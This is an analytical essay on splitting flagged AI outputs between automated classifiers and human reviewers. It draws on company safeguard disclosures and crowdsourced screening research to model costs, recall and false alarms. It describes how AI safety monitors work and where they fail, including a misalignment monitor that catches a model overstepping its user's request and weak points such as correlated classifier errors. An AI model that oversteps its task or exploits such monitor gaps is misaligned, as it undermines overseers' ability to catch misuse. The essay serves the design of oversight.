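# Dividing flagged AI outputs between a classifier and human reviewers: what studies of crowdsourced filtering predict

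## How flagged outputs reach a human reviewer

Companies that offer AI models to the public screen what those models write. Each operator publishes a usage policy that lists prohibited uses, such as building weapons or running scams. An output that breaks the policy is a violation, whether or not anyone notices it. Operators rely mostly on classifiers to detect violations. These are programs or models that score each output for how likely it is to break the policy. An output is flagged if its score leads to some further step, and cleared if the classifier lets it through and no person sees it.

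AI models can produce too many outputs for people to read them all. If a model produced 10 million outputs a day and each took one minute to read, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours of work a day, or nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A classifier can process them for very little money, but it makes mistakes that a person who can see the context might avoid, so operators have people review part of what it flags. Combining a classifier with human judgements to sort items is called hybrid filtering. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, which means paying many online workers to do small tasks, have run experiments on it.

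### One output, from score to decision

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, and the model begins to answer. OpenAI restricts this kind of help for ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its flagship models, the answer has to pass two automated checks. First, a fast topical classifier checks only whether the conversation involves biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity, so a student's virology homework would presumably be flagged too. Whatever it flags goes to a safety reasoner, a model that OpenAI trained to match answers against a list of threats, which blocks answers in the high-risk categories before any person has looked at them.

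The cheapest check comes first, because running a better one on every output would cost too much for a developer with 10 million outputs a day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares the common kinds of detector in a report on safeguards. The cheapest AI-based detectors are linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. Probes add almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain them for every new model. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier tends to cost more per output. A general-purpose model prompted to say whether a text is harmful is easy to set up but often costs the most.

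A human reviewer gets involved later, if at all, and often because of the account rather than a single answer. When an account crosses a risk threshold for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may put it through deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". The consequences range from extra monitoring and stricter blocking to a ban. The reviewer may therefore read weeks of conversations to judge what the user is trying to do, whereas a worker in a typical crowd experiment answers a fixed question about one item.

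Outputs can also enter the review queue through reports. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists reports from users and outside parties in addition to classifiers. Reports work for content that other people can see, such as a shared chat, but do little for a private conversation seen only by the person misusing the model.

### Before the user reads it, or afterwards

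Some checks run while the model is writing and can stop the answer. Because a user is waiting, these checks have to be quick, so a human can't judge each flag. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses such checks on its more capable models to protect against their use in making chemical and biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes "classifier guards" that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block the information a weapon-maker would need.

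A real-time check can trigger responses other than blocking. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's activations that pause the text being sent to the user while a separate check determines whether to resume. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, describes a gentler response, in which a weaker model answers requests flagged for offensive hacking or biology. Bansal puts the fallback rate below 5%. For the imaginary operator, 5% of outputs would be 500,000 a day, which is far too many for a review team, but the fallback is automatic and doesn't require human review.

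OpenAI's misalignment monitor looks for cases where the model itself oversteps what the user asked for. It runs alongside an AI agent's work without delaying it, and can pause or end the conversation when it detects something serious. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor steps in. In some products, the human reviewer at this point is the user, who reads an explanation of what the agent did and decides whether it may continue.

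Checks on stored transcripts can take longer, so an operator can use a bigger model and give a person time to read the entire conversation. In 2025, Anthropic argued that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they avoid the limits on delay and computing power. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring in its chemical and biological safeguards, saying in a report that the results were not actionable enough to prioritise. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic assumes in the same report that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a chemical or biological weapon, which ought to leave time for a slow check to be useful. Perhaps too few of the flagged conversations were real cases to justify reading them, but Anthropic does not say.

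After-the-fact review also depends on a stored record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic from outside contractors. About 50,000 people had this unblocked access. Nothing the classifier flagged reached a reviewer, and Anthropic could look for misuse only by running another model over the raw transcripts, which it had stored. Some of OpenAI's customers have agreements under which the company retains no data, which leaves very little for a later reviewer to read.

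### Who the reviewers are

Three kinds of people can review flagged outputs, and they differ in cost and expertise. Crowd workers take small tasks on an online marketplace and earn a few cents per judgement. Contracted moderators work shifts for an outsourcing firm and apply a client's rulebook. Specialist staff work for the AI company and may have a background in a field such as biosecurity or fraud.

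OpenAI's descriptions suggest that it does not crowdsource this review. According to its April 2026 statement on violence, *Our commitment to community safety*, "trained personnel" assess flagged accounts and conversations in context and can dismiss a case, pass it up for closer review or find that it deserves a ban. Investigators then look more deeply at a limited subset of cases, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI's transparency report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act describes a simpler process for images. When a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, the company temporarily removes the file and a human moderator decides whether it is illegal.

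Words like "personnel" and "agents" don't specify who employs the reviewers. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as describing "a small team trained on our usage policies" that can ban accounts. That sounds like staff, or at least people who stay in the job for a while. In the July 2026 update of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic mentions in-house "Safeguards experts" and a threat intelligence team that investigates sophisticated misuse across several accounts. It explicitly mentions combining classifiers with human review for election-related harms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised Microsoft employees assess flagged content from the Azure OpenAI service when the classifier is not confident enough or the context is complex.

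Privacy is one likely reason for not using crowdworkers as reviewers. Flagged conversations can contain medical details, trade secrets or confessions. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which would be hard to enforce on anonymous marketplace workers. The Frontier Model Forum says human review may be harder to exploit than automated checks, at least in the near term, and is better suited to grey areas of policy. It also says human review is slow and difficult to scale.

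### Counting the mistakes

A classifier and a reviewer can each make two kinds of error. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 outputs that pass through one classifier and one reviewer, who looks at everything the classifier flags.

| | Violations | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the reviewer agrees | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Flagged, but the reviewer dismisses the flag | 2 | 54 | 56 |
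| Cleared by the classifier | 5 | 915 | 920 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are violations, here 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. Real base rates are probably much lower, but the table would then need far more outputs to include any violations.

The classifier flags 80 outputs, and 20 of them are violations. Its *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are violations, is therefore 25%. The other 60 are *false alarms*, harmless outputs that the process flags or blocks. *Recall*, the share of violations caught, can be measured for the classifier alone or for the whole process. The classifier alone catches 20 of the 25 violations, a recall of 80%. The whole process catches 18, or 72%, because the reviewer judges two of the flagged violations harmless. The other seven are *misses*, violations that the classifier clears or a reviewer judges harmless.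 Crowd researchers call a miss a false exclusion and a false alarm a false inclusion.

Two more measures describe the reviewer. *Sensitivity* is the share of violations the reviewer recognises, here 18 of the 20 that arrive. *Specificity* is the share of harmless outputs the reviewer passes, here 54 of 60. Both are 90%, but six of the 24 outputs the reviewer marks as violations, or a quarter, are harmless, because the queue contains three times as many harmless outputs as violations.

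Recall usually trades off against precision. If the operator lowers the score at which the classifier flags an output, the classifier will generally catch some of the five violations it now clears, but it will also send more harmless outputs to the reviewer. The operator can work out precision from the review queue, to the extent that it trusts its reviewers, but it can't work out recall that way because nobody reads the cleared outputs, which include the five violations and 915 harmless outputs.

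### What the companies leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly describe the design of their processes in fair detail, but they say very little about the results of human review.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. This count doesn't include how many flags people read to arrive at those reports, or how many of the flags turned out to be harmless.

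OpenAI reports its automated misuse monitor's performance on a test set of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples. A deliberately hard test set is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it cannot show the monitor's precision in daily use, because precision depends on the base rate and the mixture in the test set is artificial. OpenAI also does not report in the system card what share of flagged accounts are manually reviewed. In its statement on violence, it writes as though trained personnel assess every flagged account or conversation. The two descriptions concern different harms, so they do not necessarily conflict, but a reader cannot tell from them what share of all flagged cases a person sees.

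Reviewer accuracy is the biggest gap in the published information. OpenAI's European report for 2024 has a section on indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, but it contains no error rate for human reviewers. OpenAI says there that trained agents typically identify the violations behind account terminations through manual review, and that internal experts regularly check the agents' work. For the classifier, the company reports a 42% improvement on an internal test that combines precision and recall, but not the starting value. EU law requires regular reports on automated tools and human moderation resources, and OpenAI has since published a report for 2025.

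Anthropic's published description of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons includes no stage at which a person reads flagged outputs, though Anthropic withheld one subsection for public safety. It does describe people vetting customers who want an exemption from the classifiers, and bounties for outside hackers who get around them. Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about account suspensions. According to No AI Lockout, a small website that tracks suspensions, Anthropic has a public table of lockouts and appeals, and OpenAI has no comparable single table. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) adds case studies of misuse that the company disrupted, but these don't show how much misuse goes undetected.

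Social media companies have gone further, partly because regulators have pressed them for longer. TikTok (2025) reported removing around 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of that year, with an accuracy rate of 99.2%. However, a process can have high accuracy and still miss many violations. The process in the table above handles 987 of 1,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 98.7%, but misses more than a quarter of the violations. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 97.5% accurate. If a company computes accuracy only on its removals, the figure is a kind of precision and doesn't measure misses.

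These disclosures don't show what a given split between classifier and reviewers costs or how many violations it misses. The crowdsourcing researchers measured both against known answers, but their reviewers were mostly crowd workers, the items they were looking for were fairly common, and nobody had written those items to fool the checks. It is unclear how far their results apply to a company with expert reviewers, rare violations, and some users who are trying not to be caught.

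## What the crowd filtering studies measured and what they predict

Most of the crowd experiments involve filtering scientific papers. Researchers writing a systematic review, a study that gathers all the evidence on one question, start with a database search that returns thousands of records. They then read titles and abstracts and discard the irrelevant ones, which can take months. In the comparison with AI outputs, a relevant paper corresponds to a violation and an irrelevant paper to a harmless output, so discarding a relevant paper is a miss and keeping an irrelevant one is a false alarm.

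### When to stop asking

Crowd workers make mistakes, so researchers usually ask several of them about each item. In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues (2012) worked out when to stop asking. Workers in their setting answer yes or no to a question about an item, such as whether a photo shows a scientist. Every answer costs the same, and there is no classifier.

The method uses a grid, with the number of yes answers on one axis and the number of no answers on the other. Each new answer moves the item one step along the grid. A strategy specifies, for every point, whether to accept the item, reject it or ask another worker. One simple strategy stops at four yeses or four noes, so it takes between four and seven answers.

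The chance of a mistake at each stopping point follows from the workers' error rates. Suppose half of the items are positive, and workers wrongly reject 10% of the positives and wrongly accept 20% of the negatives. The probability that an item is positive and gets two yeses in a row is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The probability that it is negative and gets two yeses is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Accepting an item after two yeses is therefore wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.02 / (0.405 + 0.02) ≈ 0.05.

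Parameswaran and colleagues wrote programs that look for the strategy with the fewest expected questions, given a limit on the average error. In one example, 60% of items are positive, workers wrongly reject 25% of the positives and wrongly accept 20% of the negatives, and the error limit is 5%. With a cap of 14 questions per item, one of their methods needed about 3.85 questions on average, while the best strategy that stops at a fixed number of yeses or noes needed about 5.6. At 10 cents a question, that would save about $175,000 on a million items. The method needs fewer questions because it asks few about items where the early answers agree. In another example, the expected number of questions rose more than proportionally with the workers' error rate. All of these figures were calculated from assumed error rates, not measured with real workers.

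When positives are very rare, the method can choose a strategy that catches none of them. If one output in 1,000 is a violation, clearing everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. This easily meets a 5% error limit and needs no reviewers, so the method would choose it. Parameswaran and colleagues also consider a stricter limit that applies at every stopping point, for cases such as disease screening where errors are disastrous, but clearing everything would meet that limit too. An operator that wants to catch rare violations therefore has to give misses a separate weight. Such an operator may find one result from *CrowdScreen* useful. When positives are rare, the best strategies judge an item negative after a few noes but require more answers before judging it positive.

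*CrowdScreen* assumes that all workers are equally accurate, that all items are equally hard, and that workers err independently of one another. A follow-up paper, *Optimal Crowd-Powered Rating and Filtering Algorithms* (Parameswaran, Boyd and colleagues, 2014), drops several of these assumptions and lets the process start from a classifier's estimate for each item. In its content moderation example, an image classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be unsuitable, and people spend their time on the pictures that are hard to judge automatically.

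The researchers tested their method for handling workers who differ in accuracy on 25,000 pieces of student work from an online course in which students graded each other. Taking each grader's accuracy into account cut the error by about 30% at the same cost. Instructors had graded only a small test set, so for the rest the researchers treated an estimate based on all the students' scores as the correct grade.

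### Adding classifiers

A group centred on the University of Trento combined crowd workers and machine classifiers in one algorithm. *Crowd-Machine Collaboration for Item Screening* (Krivosheev, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2018) is the short version, and *Combining Crowd and Machines for Multi-predicate Item Screening* (Krivosheev, Casati and colleagues, 2019) is the full one. In both, a paper being screened is excluded if it fails any one of several criteria.

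The process starts by testing the classifiers, because they may come from earlier reviews on other topics and their accuracy on this one is unknown. Experts label a small set of papers, 20 in the 2018 simulations and 50 in the 2019 ones, and the algorithm keeps a classifier only if there is a 95% probability that it is right more than half the time. With 50 test papers, a classifier has to get at least 31 right.

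The algorithm then combines the remaining classifiers and runs them on all the papers. It uses their output as a prior, an estimate of how likely each paper is to fail each criterion before anyone has voted, and doesn't exclude any papers yet. Crowd workers label a first batch of papers, usually about 50, on every criterion. The algorithm uses these labels to estimate how many papers each criterion excludes and how often workers judge it correctly.

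After that, the algorithm buys votes for each paper on the criterion that is likely to exclude it with the fewest votes, and updates its estimate after every answer. Suppose the classifiers give a 90% probability that a paper fails a criterion, and workers judge that criterion correctly 80% of the time. If one worker says that the paper fails, the probability rises to about 97%. A second such vote raises it above 99%, and the algorithm excludes the paper.

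Without classifiers, the starting estimate would be the share of all papers that fail the criterion. If that share were 30%, the algorithm would need four agreeing votes to pass 99%, so the classifiers save two of those votes in this example. A wrong classifier estimate can also do little harm, because workers' votes can correct it. If the first two workers both say that the paper meets the criterion, the estimated probability that it fails drops from 90% to 36%.

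When the algorithm estimates that deciding on a paper would take too many votes, it stops buying votes on that paper and leaves it for the experts. *CrowdRev* (Ramirez, Krivosheev and colleagues, 2018) describes a working platform built on the crowd-only version of the algorithm, with a hybrid option. The platform can stop collecting votes on a paper, on a criterion or on the entire task. The initial batch of votes costs about $6 per criterion, so a user whose task turns out to be too hard for the crowd loses little.

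### Loss and price ratio

Krivosheev and colleagues measure the errors with a loss:

Loss = *k* × misses + false alarms

Here *k* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. It was 5 in the 2018 simulations and 10 in the 2019 ones. The 2019 paper justifies weighting misses more heavily with cases such as credit card fraud and social media posts linked to crime, where overlooking an item is often worse than showing a person a harmless one.

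They measure the cost with the price ratio, which compares the process with having experts judge everything:

Price ratio = (votes + false alarms × expert cost) ÷ (items × expert cost)

One vote costs 1, and the expert cost is the price of one expert judgement, measured in votes. The formula includes false alarms because an expert has to read every irrelevant paper that the crowd failed to exclude.

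Suppose there are 1,000 papers, a vote costs 1 and an expert judgement costs 20. The process uses 3,000 votes and leaves 100 false alarms for experts to judge. The votes cost 3,000 and the expert judgements cost 100 × 20 = 2,000, for a total of 5,000. Having experts judge every paper would cost 1,000 × 20 = 20,000, so the price ratio is 5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25.

The formula leaves out some costs that a company would have to pay. It excludes the experts' time on relevant papers, presumably because anyone writing a review has to read those anyway. If 300 of the 1,000 papers were relevant and all of them reached an expert, counting that time would raise the ratio from 0.25 to 0.55. The omission matters much less when violations are rare, since 10 relevant papers would add only 0.01. The formula also excludes the experts' work on 50 test papers, which would add another 0.05, and the cost of building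 the classifiers.

### What the hybrid process saved

Krivosheev and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly in simulations. The main simulation in the 2019 paper uses four criteria and 1,000 papers, 30% of them relevant. Ten classifiers have accuracies drawn at random between 50% and 95%, which the algorithm isn't given in advance. An expert judgement costs as much as 20 votes.

The simulation also varied the error correlation, which is the probability that one classifier is wrong on a paper given that another is. At every level from 0 to 0.9, the hybrid process had a lower loss and price ratio than the crowd alone. The classifiers alone were competitive only when they were accurate and their errors were uncorrelated, and they got worse quickly with even a little correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the hybrid process found 96% to 97% of the relevant papers.

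Krivosheev and colleagues reported that the hybrid process had a slightly higher loss than a typical expert, at a much lower cost. An expert who is right 95% of the time would miss 15 of the 300 relevant papers and keep 35 of the 700 irrelevant ones. With *k* at 10, the expert's loss is 10 × 15 + 35 = 185, or 0.185 per paper.

In the 2018 simulations, the hybrid process cost between 7.4% and 53.7% less than the crowd alone at a similar loss. Higher correlation made it more expensive. When the classifiers' accuracies ranged from 40% to 80%, the savings fell to about half their size, and with a range of 30% to 70% they fell to about a quarter. In the 2019 study, the savings for that last range fell only to about half, possibly because it used more test papers to weed out bad classifiers. The savings vary so widely that it is hard to predict what an operator would gain without measuring its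 own classifiers.

Krivosheev and colleagues also compared using the classifiers as a prior with letting them make the final decision. When the classifiers' errors were highly correlated, letting a simple combination that treated them as independent make the final decision lost many relevant papers. More accurate classifiers made this worse, because their agreement pushed the estimate past the 99% threshold even when they were all wrong. Using the same combination as a prior removed most of the problem, because at least one worker still voted on every paper. Once workers voted, a more sophisticated way of combining the classifiers helped very little, which surprised the researchers.

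The crowd experiment was much smaller. 147 workers on the Mechanical Turk marketplace cast 3,000 votes on 100 papers, ten votes for each paper on each of three criteria. They judged whether a paper described a study of people over 65, whether the study used technology, and whether it tested an intervention. They did barely better than chance on the last question. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 80% for the workers and from 50% to 80% for classifiers trained on a fifth of the data.

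When Krivosheev and colleagues ran further simulations with these figures, the hybrid process still had an advantage, but the results varied a lot from run to run. The experts' labels were also not fully reliable. In about half of the cases where the researchers disagreed with the crowd, the crowd was right or the decision was debatable.

### Finding clinical trials

Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research, uses a classifier and a crowd of volunteers in its regular work. The volunteers read a record and decide whether it describes a randomised controlled trial, a study that assigns people to treatments by chance.

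Wallace, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying reports of randomized controlled trials (RCTs)*, tested a split in which the classifier excluded records that were very unlikely to be trials and the crowd judged the rest. They estimated that this found 95% to 99% of the trials with 60% to 80% less effort than manual screening alone. In Cochrane's process for the medical database Embase, "very unlikely" meant an estimated probability below 10% (Marshall, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2018, *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials*). Only about 4% of the records from the initial search were trials. This screening is closer to an AI company's situation than the Trento simulations are, because positives are uncommon and nobody reads what the classifier excludes.

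According to *Working with a new kind of team* (Noel-Storr, 2019), a record needs four agreeing volunteer votes in a row. If anyone disagrees or is unsure, the record goes to a more experienced screener, called a resolver, as about 15% of records do. Experts checked the rule on 6,041 records. The crowd missed four trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records, for a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 99.0%. By then the classifier was handling about 70% of all incoming records.

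Cochrane's information specialists wanted a classifier that kept at least 99% of trials, even if this saved less work. In *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021) used 49,025 records, including 1,587 trials, to set the threshold. At that threshold, only 8% of the records that the classifier kept were trials, which means it kept roughly 40% of all the records. They tested it on 44,007 studies from published Cochrane reviews, and it missed 224, or 0.5%. The test could include only studies that earlier searches had found, so it doesn't show how well the classifier recognizes trials that those searches missed.

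If an AI company copied this threshold and its classifier flagged 40% of 10 million outputs a day, people would have to read 4 million outputs daily. At a minute each, that would take more than 8,000 reviewers. Cochrane can use a cautious threshold partly because it has far fewer records and thousands of volunteers.

Adding a second automated check can reduce the number of records people have to read. *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* compares the classifier with search filters, which are fixed lists of search terms. In three case studies, both found every study that the reviews had included, but the classifier left people an average of 34% more records to read than the filters did. Compared with the filters alone, using both together cut the reading by more than half in two of the cases and by 13% to 17% in the other.

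The volunteers did less well on harder questions, such as whether a record was relevant to a particular topic, not just whether it was a trial. *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* reports on four reviews that asked them to judge relevance. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026) had the crowd screen records for a review of a psychological treatment. Their own team screened the same records, so they could count what the crowd missed.

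| Question for the crowd | Records | Relevant | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a randomised trial? (Noel-Storr) | 6,041 | about 7% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Is it relevant to quarantine? | 5,606 | 0.8% | 95.7% | 70.9% |
| Is it relevant to following infection control rules? | 3,367 | 1.0% | 96.9% | 73.0% |
| Is it relevant to universal screening for COVID-19? | 4,378 | 0.4% | 94.4% | 70.5% |
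| Is it relevant to convalescent plasma? | 948 | 1.3% | 100% | 88.7% |
| Is it relevant to the social anxiety review? (Kennett and colleagues) | 10,198 | 1.2% | 89% | 96% |

In the quarantine review, only 45 of the 1,662 records the crowd kept were relevant, a precision of 2.7%. In the social anxiety review, the crowd missed 14 of 123 eligible studies. Kennett and colleagues blame the complicated criteria and the short training, which used five practice records, compared with 20 for the question about trials. They recommend that at least one reviewer still screen the records.

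A crowd doesn't always do worse on a question of relevance. Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues (2021) reported in *Citation screening using crowdsourcing and machine learning produced accurate results* that, in a test on another Cochrane review, neither the classifier nor the crowd lost any of the included studies. But the crowd's specificity was 80.7%, so it also kept nearly a fifth of the irrelevant records it saw.

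Noel-Storr warned in 2019 that this kind of crowdsourcing works badly for subjective questions. The 99% figures are probably too optimistic for AI outputs, because it is much less clear-cut whether a user who asks about a virus means harm than whether a record describes a trial, which is largely a matter of fact.

### Language models as screeners

The crowd studies assume that people judge more accurately than the machine and can correct it. Language models have made that assumption doubtful. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares the otto-SR system with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant papers and the researchers found 81.7%, and specificity was about 98% for both. In a repeat and update of 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews.

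If the machine finds more than the person does, a human check can lower recall. Suppose a researcher had to confirm every paper that otto-SR selected, and their errors were unrelated. Together they would find about 0.967 × 0.817, or 79%, of the relevant papers, compared with 96.7% for otto-SR alone. They would also have almost no false alarms. This check would therefore suit a company that mainly wants to avoid banning innocent users, but not one that mainly wants to avoid misses.

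Results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compares three models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and cut the reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut it by as much as 99% but found only 77% to 89% of the studies. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* describes a test of 515 prompts. The prompts with the highest recall found 98.8% of the relevant papers, but they also kept more than 91% of the irrelevant ones, so they saved little work. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

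High savings can therefore be misleading unless recall and false alarms are reported with them. One evaluation of three small models estimated that a majority vote among them would cut the workload by 79% to 91%. That estimate prompted a commentary on how to interpret such figures, *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The price ratio avoids part of the problem because false alarms raise it. It still has to be read alongside the loss, since a process that excluded every paper would have a price ratio near zero.

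People can also use a classifier as an aid while still making the decisions themselves. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* describes a newer classifier trained on the Cochrane volunteers' labels. People who screened with its help saved time and found more of the trials, so the volunteers' earlier labels reduced later work too.

### Five predictions

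These results lead to five predictions for a company that divides flagged outputs between classifiers and people. Each prediction depends on an assumption that the company can check.

1. A mix of classifiers and people costs less than people alone at the same loss. This held throughout the Trento simulations, and Cochrane saved even more work. It assumes that the company already has classifiers that beat chance on its own outputs and that don't all fail on the same ones. A company that buys two classifiers trained on the same data may be paying twice for nearly the same judgement.

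2. A weak classifier helps as a prior, and less as a verdict. It can tell the company where to spend reviewers' time even if it is wrong fairly often. The assumption is that somebody looks at the item afterwards and can overrule the classifier. For an output that no person will see, the classifier's score is the verdict, whatever the company calls it.

3. Extra votes on an item reduce errors, but with falling returns. In the example with two workers, the first vote raised the probability from 90% to 97%, and the second raised it only from 97% to just over 99%. This assumes that the voters err independently, which may not be true of reviewers who learned the policy from the same trainer.

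4. Hard items should go early to someone better. Once workers do barely better than chance, as on the question about interventions, buying more of their votes is a waste of money. The prediction assumes that a better judge exists and has time, and that the process can tell which items are hard. Cochrane relies on disagreement and "unsure" votes for this. An item that fools everybody in the same way produces neither, so it would never reach the resolver.

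5. As experts get dearer, the savings level off at a limit set by false alarms. In the example with 1,000 papers, raising the expert cost from 20 to 100 votes lowers the price ratio from 0.25 to 0.13, and raising it to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.103. It can't go below 0.10, because experts still have to read 100 papers out of 1,000. For the quarantine review the limit would be 0.29, even if the volunteers' votes were free. The assumption is that an expert reads every false alarm at full price. If a specialist can dismiss obvious ones in seconds, the limit is lower.

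The limit on savings is probably the most useful of these results for planning. A company with expensive specialists would save little by paying its first-line reviewers less, and more by having them pass on fewer harmless outputs. It must do this without missing more harmful ones, since each miss may count as much as ten or more false alarms.

### Where the settings differ

Krivosheev and colleagues designed their algorithm for literature reviews, each of which has its own criteria and a finite pool of papers. Training a good classifier for one review may therefore cost more than it saves. A company with 10 million outputs a day applies the same policy every day, so it can train classifiers on its reviewers' decisions, as Cochrane did with 280,620 records that its volunteers had labelled. The company's classifiers should therefore be much better than the simulated ones.

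But an endless stream also changes over time. Cochrane trained its classifier on records that entered Embase between 2014 and 2016, and the classifier was more likely to miss older records than recent ones. A company's classifier could likewise miss kinds of misuse that appeared after its training.

Positives were also common in the Trento simulations, at 30% of papers. Krivosheev and colleagues noticed that the algorithm did worse when a single criterion excluded most of the papers. The estimated share of papers to exclude started so close to the 99% threshold that a few mistaken votes could exclude a relevant paper. They found that lowering this estimate by about 20% corrected the problem. The problem is worse if fewer than one output in 100 is a violation, because the average output is then past the threshold before anyone votes.

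The queue of flagged outputs resembles the simulations more closely than the whole stream does. In the table of 1,000 invented outputs, the queue had a precision of 25%. The predictions about extra votes and hard items should carry over fairly well to a queue like that, but they may not carry over to one with a precision of 2.7%, as in the quarantine review.

The hybrid algorithm requires at least one human vote on every item. For 10 million outputs a day, that would take the nearly 21,000 reviewers the company was trying to avoid hiring. The company therefore has to let the classifier clear most outputs alone, so reviewers can't correct its misses, and the process can't catch more violations than the classifier flags. Cochrane accepts the same limitation, but only after testing its classifier on tens of thousands of known trials. Few companies are likely to have a comparable collection of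 known violations, especially of the rarest and most dangerous kinds.

Finally, the 2018 paper assumes for simplicity that experts are always right, and the loss in both crowd studies counts a relevant paper as safe once it reaches an expert. But specialists who review AI outputs make mistakes. If they recognise only 90% of the violations that reach them, one in ten will be missed even after the company has paid for the classifier, the first reviewers and the specialist.

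## Estimating how rare violations are and what each error costs

The number of reviewers a company needs depends mainly on how many harmless outputs its classifier flags. The number of violations the company misses depends on the base rate and the recall of each stage. All of these are hard to measure when violations are rare, and a small error in one can make a staffing plan wrong by hundreds of people.

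### The running example

Suppose that 0.1% of the imaginary operator's 10 million daily outputs are violations. That makes 10,000 violations a day among 9,990,000 harmless outputs. The 0.1% is an assumption, but an audit of hate speech found a similarly low base rate of 0.29%. The classifier flags 90% of the violations (its recall) and 1% of the harmless outputs (its false alarm rate).

It therefore flags 9,000 violations and 99,900 harmless outputs, or 108,900 outputs. Its precision is 9,000 / 108,900, or 8.3%, so about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. Reading a flagged output and the conversation around it might take five minutes. Reviewing all the flags would then take 9,075 hours a day, or about 1,134 reviewers working eight hours each without a break.

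Now suppose a better classifier has the same recall but a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags the same 9,000 violations but only 9,990 harmless outputs. The total drops to 18,990 flags, precision rises to 47%, and about 198 reviewers are enough. By comparison, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only 1,000 flags a day, or about ten reviewers.

The figure of 198 reviewers assumes that recall stays at 90%, which it probably wouldn't if the operator merely made the existing classifier stricter.

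The ratio of false alarms to real cases is much worse for the rarest violations. If one output in a million helps somebody build a weapon, there are ten such outputs a day. A separate classifier for them with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag nine of them and about 100,000 harmless outputs, so reviewers would read roughly 11,000 flags for each real case.

### Recall across stages

Reviewers also miss violations. If their sensitivity is 80%, they recognise 7,200 of the 9,000 violations that reach them. Recall multiplies across stages, so the whole process has a recall of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Of the 2,800 missed violations, the classifier cleared 1,000 and the reviewers dismissed 1,800.

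Each additional stage that must agree lowers the total further. If a specialist with 90% sensitivity must confirm every case, the process catches 6,480 violations, or 65%. Without the specialist, a perfect classifier would not help much, because the reviewers would limit the total to 8,000. Keeping the old classifier but raising the reviewers' sensitivity to 90% would bring the total to 8,100.

The multiplication is correct only if the operator measures reviewer sensitivity on violations that the classifier has flagged. Training exercises with obvious cases would probably overstate reviewers' sensitivity on the real queue.

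Recall is higher when any one of several checks can catch a violation alone than when they must all agree. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document for its image generator, reports results for one check on the user's prompt and another on the finished image, and counts a violation as caught if either check catches it. If two checks each catch 80% of violations and err independently, at least one will catch 96%, whereas requiring both to agree would catch 64%. Real checks tend to miss some of the same violations, so OpenAI also reports how many the prompt check catches that the image check does not. Accepting a flag from either check also produces more false alarms. Two independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless outputs would together flag nearly 2%.

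### Estimating the base rate

The obvious way to estimate a base rate is to label a random sample. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains 10 violations on average, but it could easily contain 5 or 17. An operator that finds 5 would estimate the rate at half its true value.

To estimate a violation rate of 0.1% to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 384 violations in its sample, and therefore about 384,000 labelled outputs. At five minutes each, labelling them would take 4,000 reviewer-days. Even if 1,000 random outputs are all harmless, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

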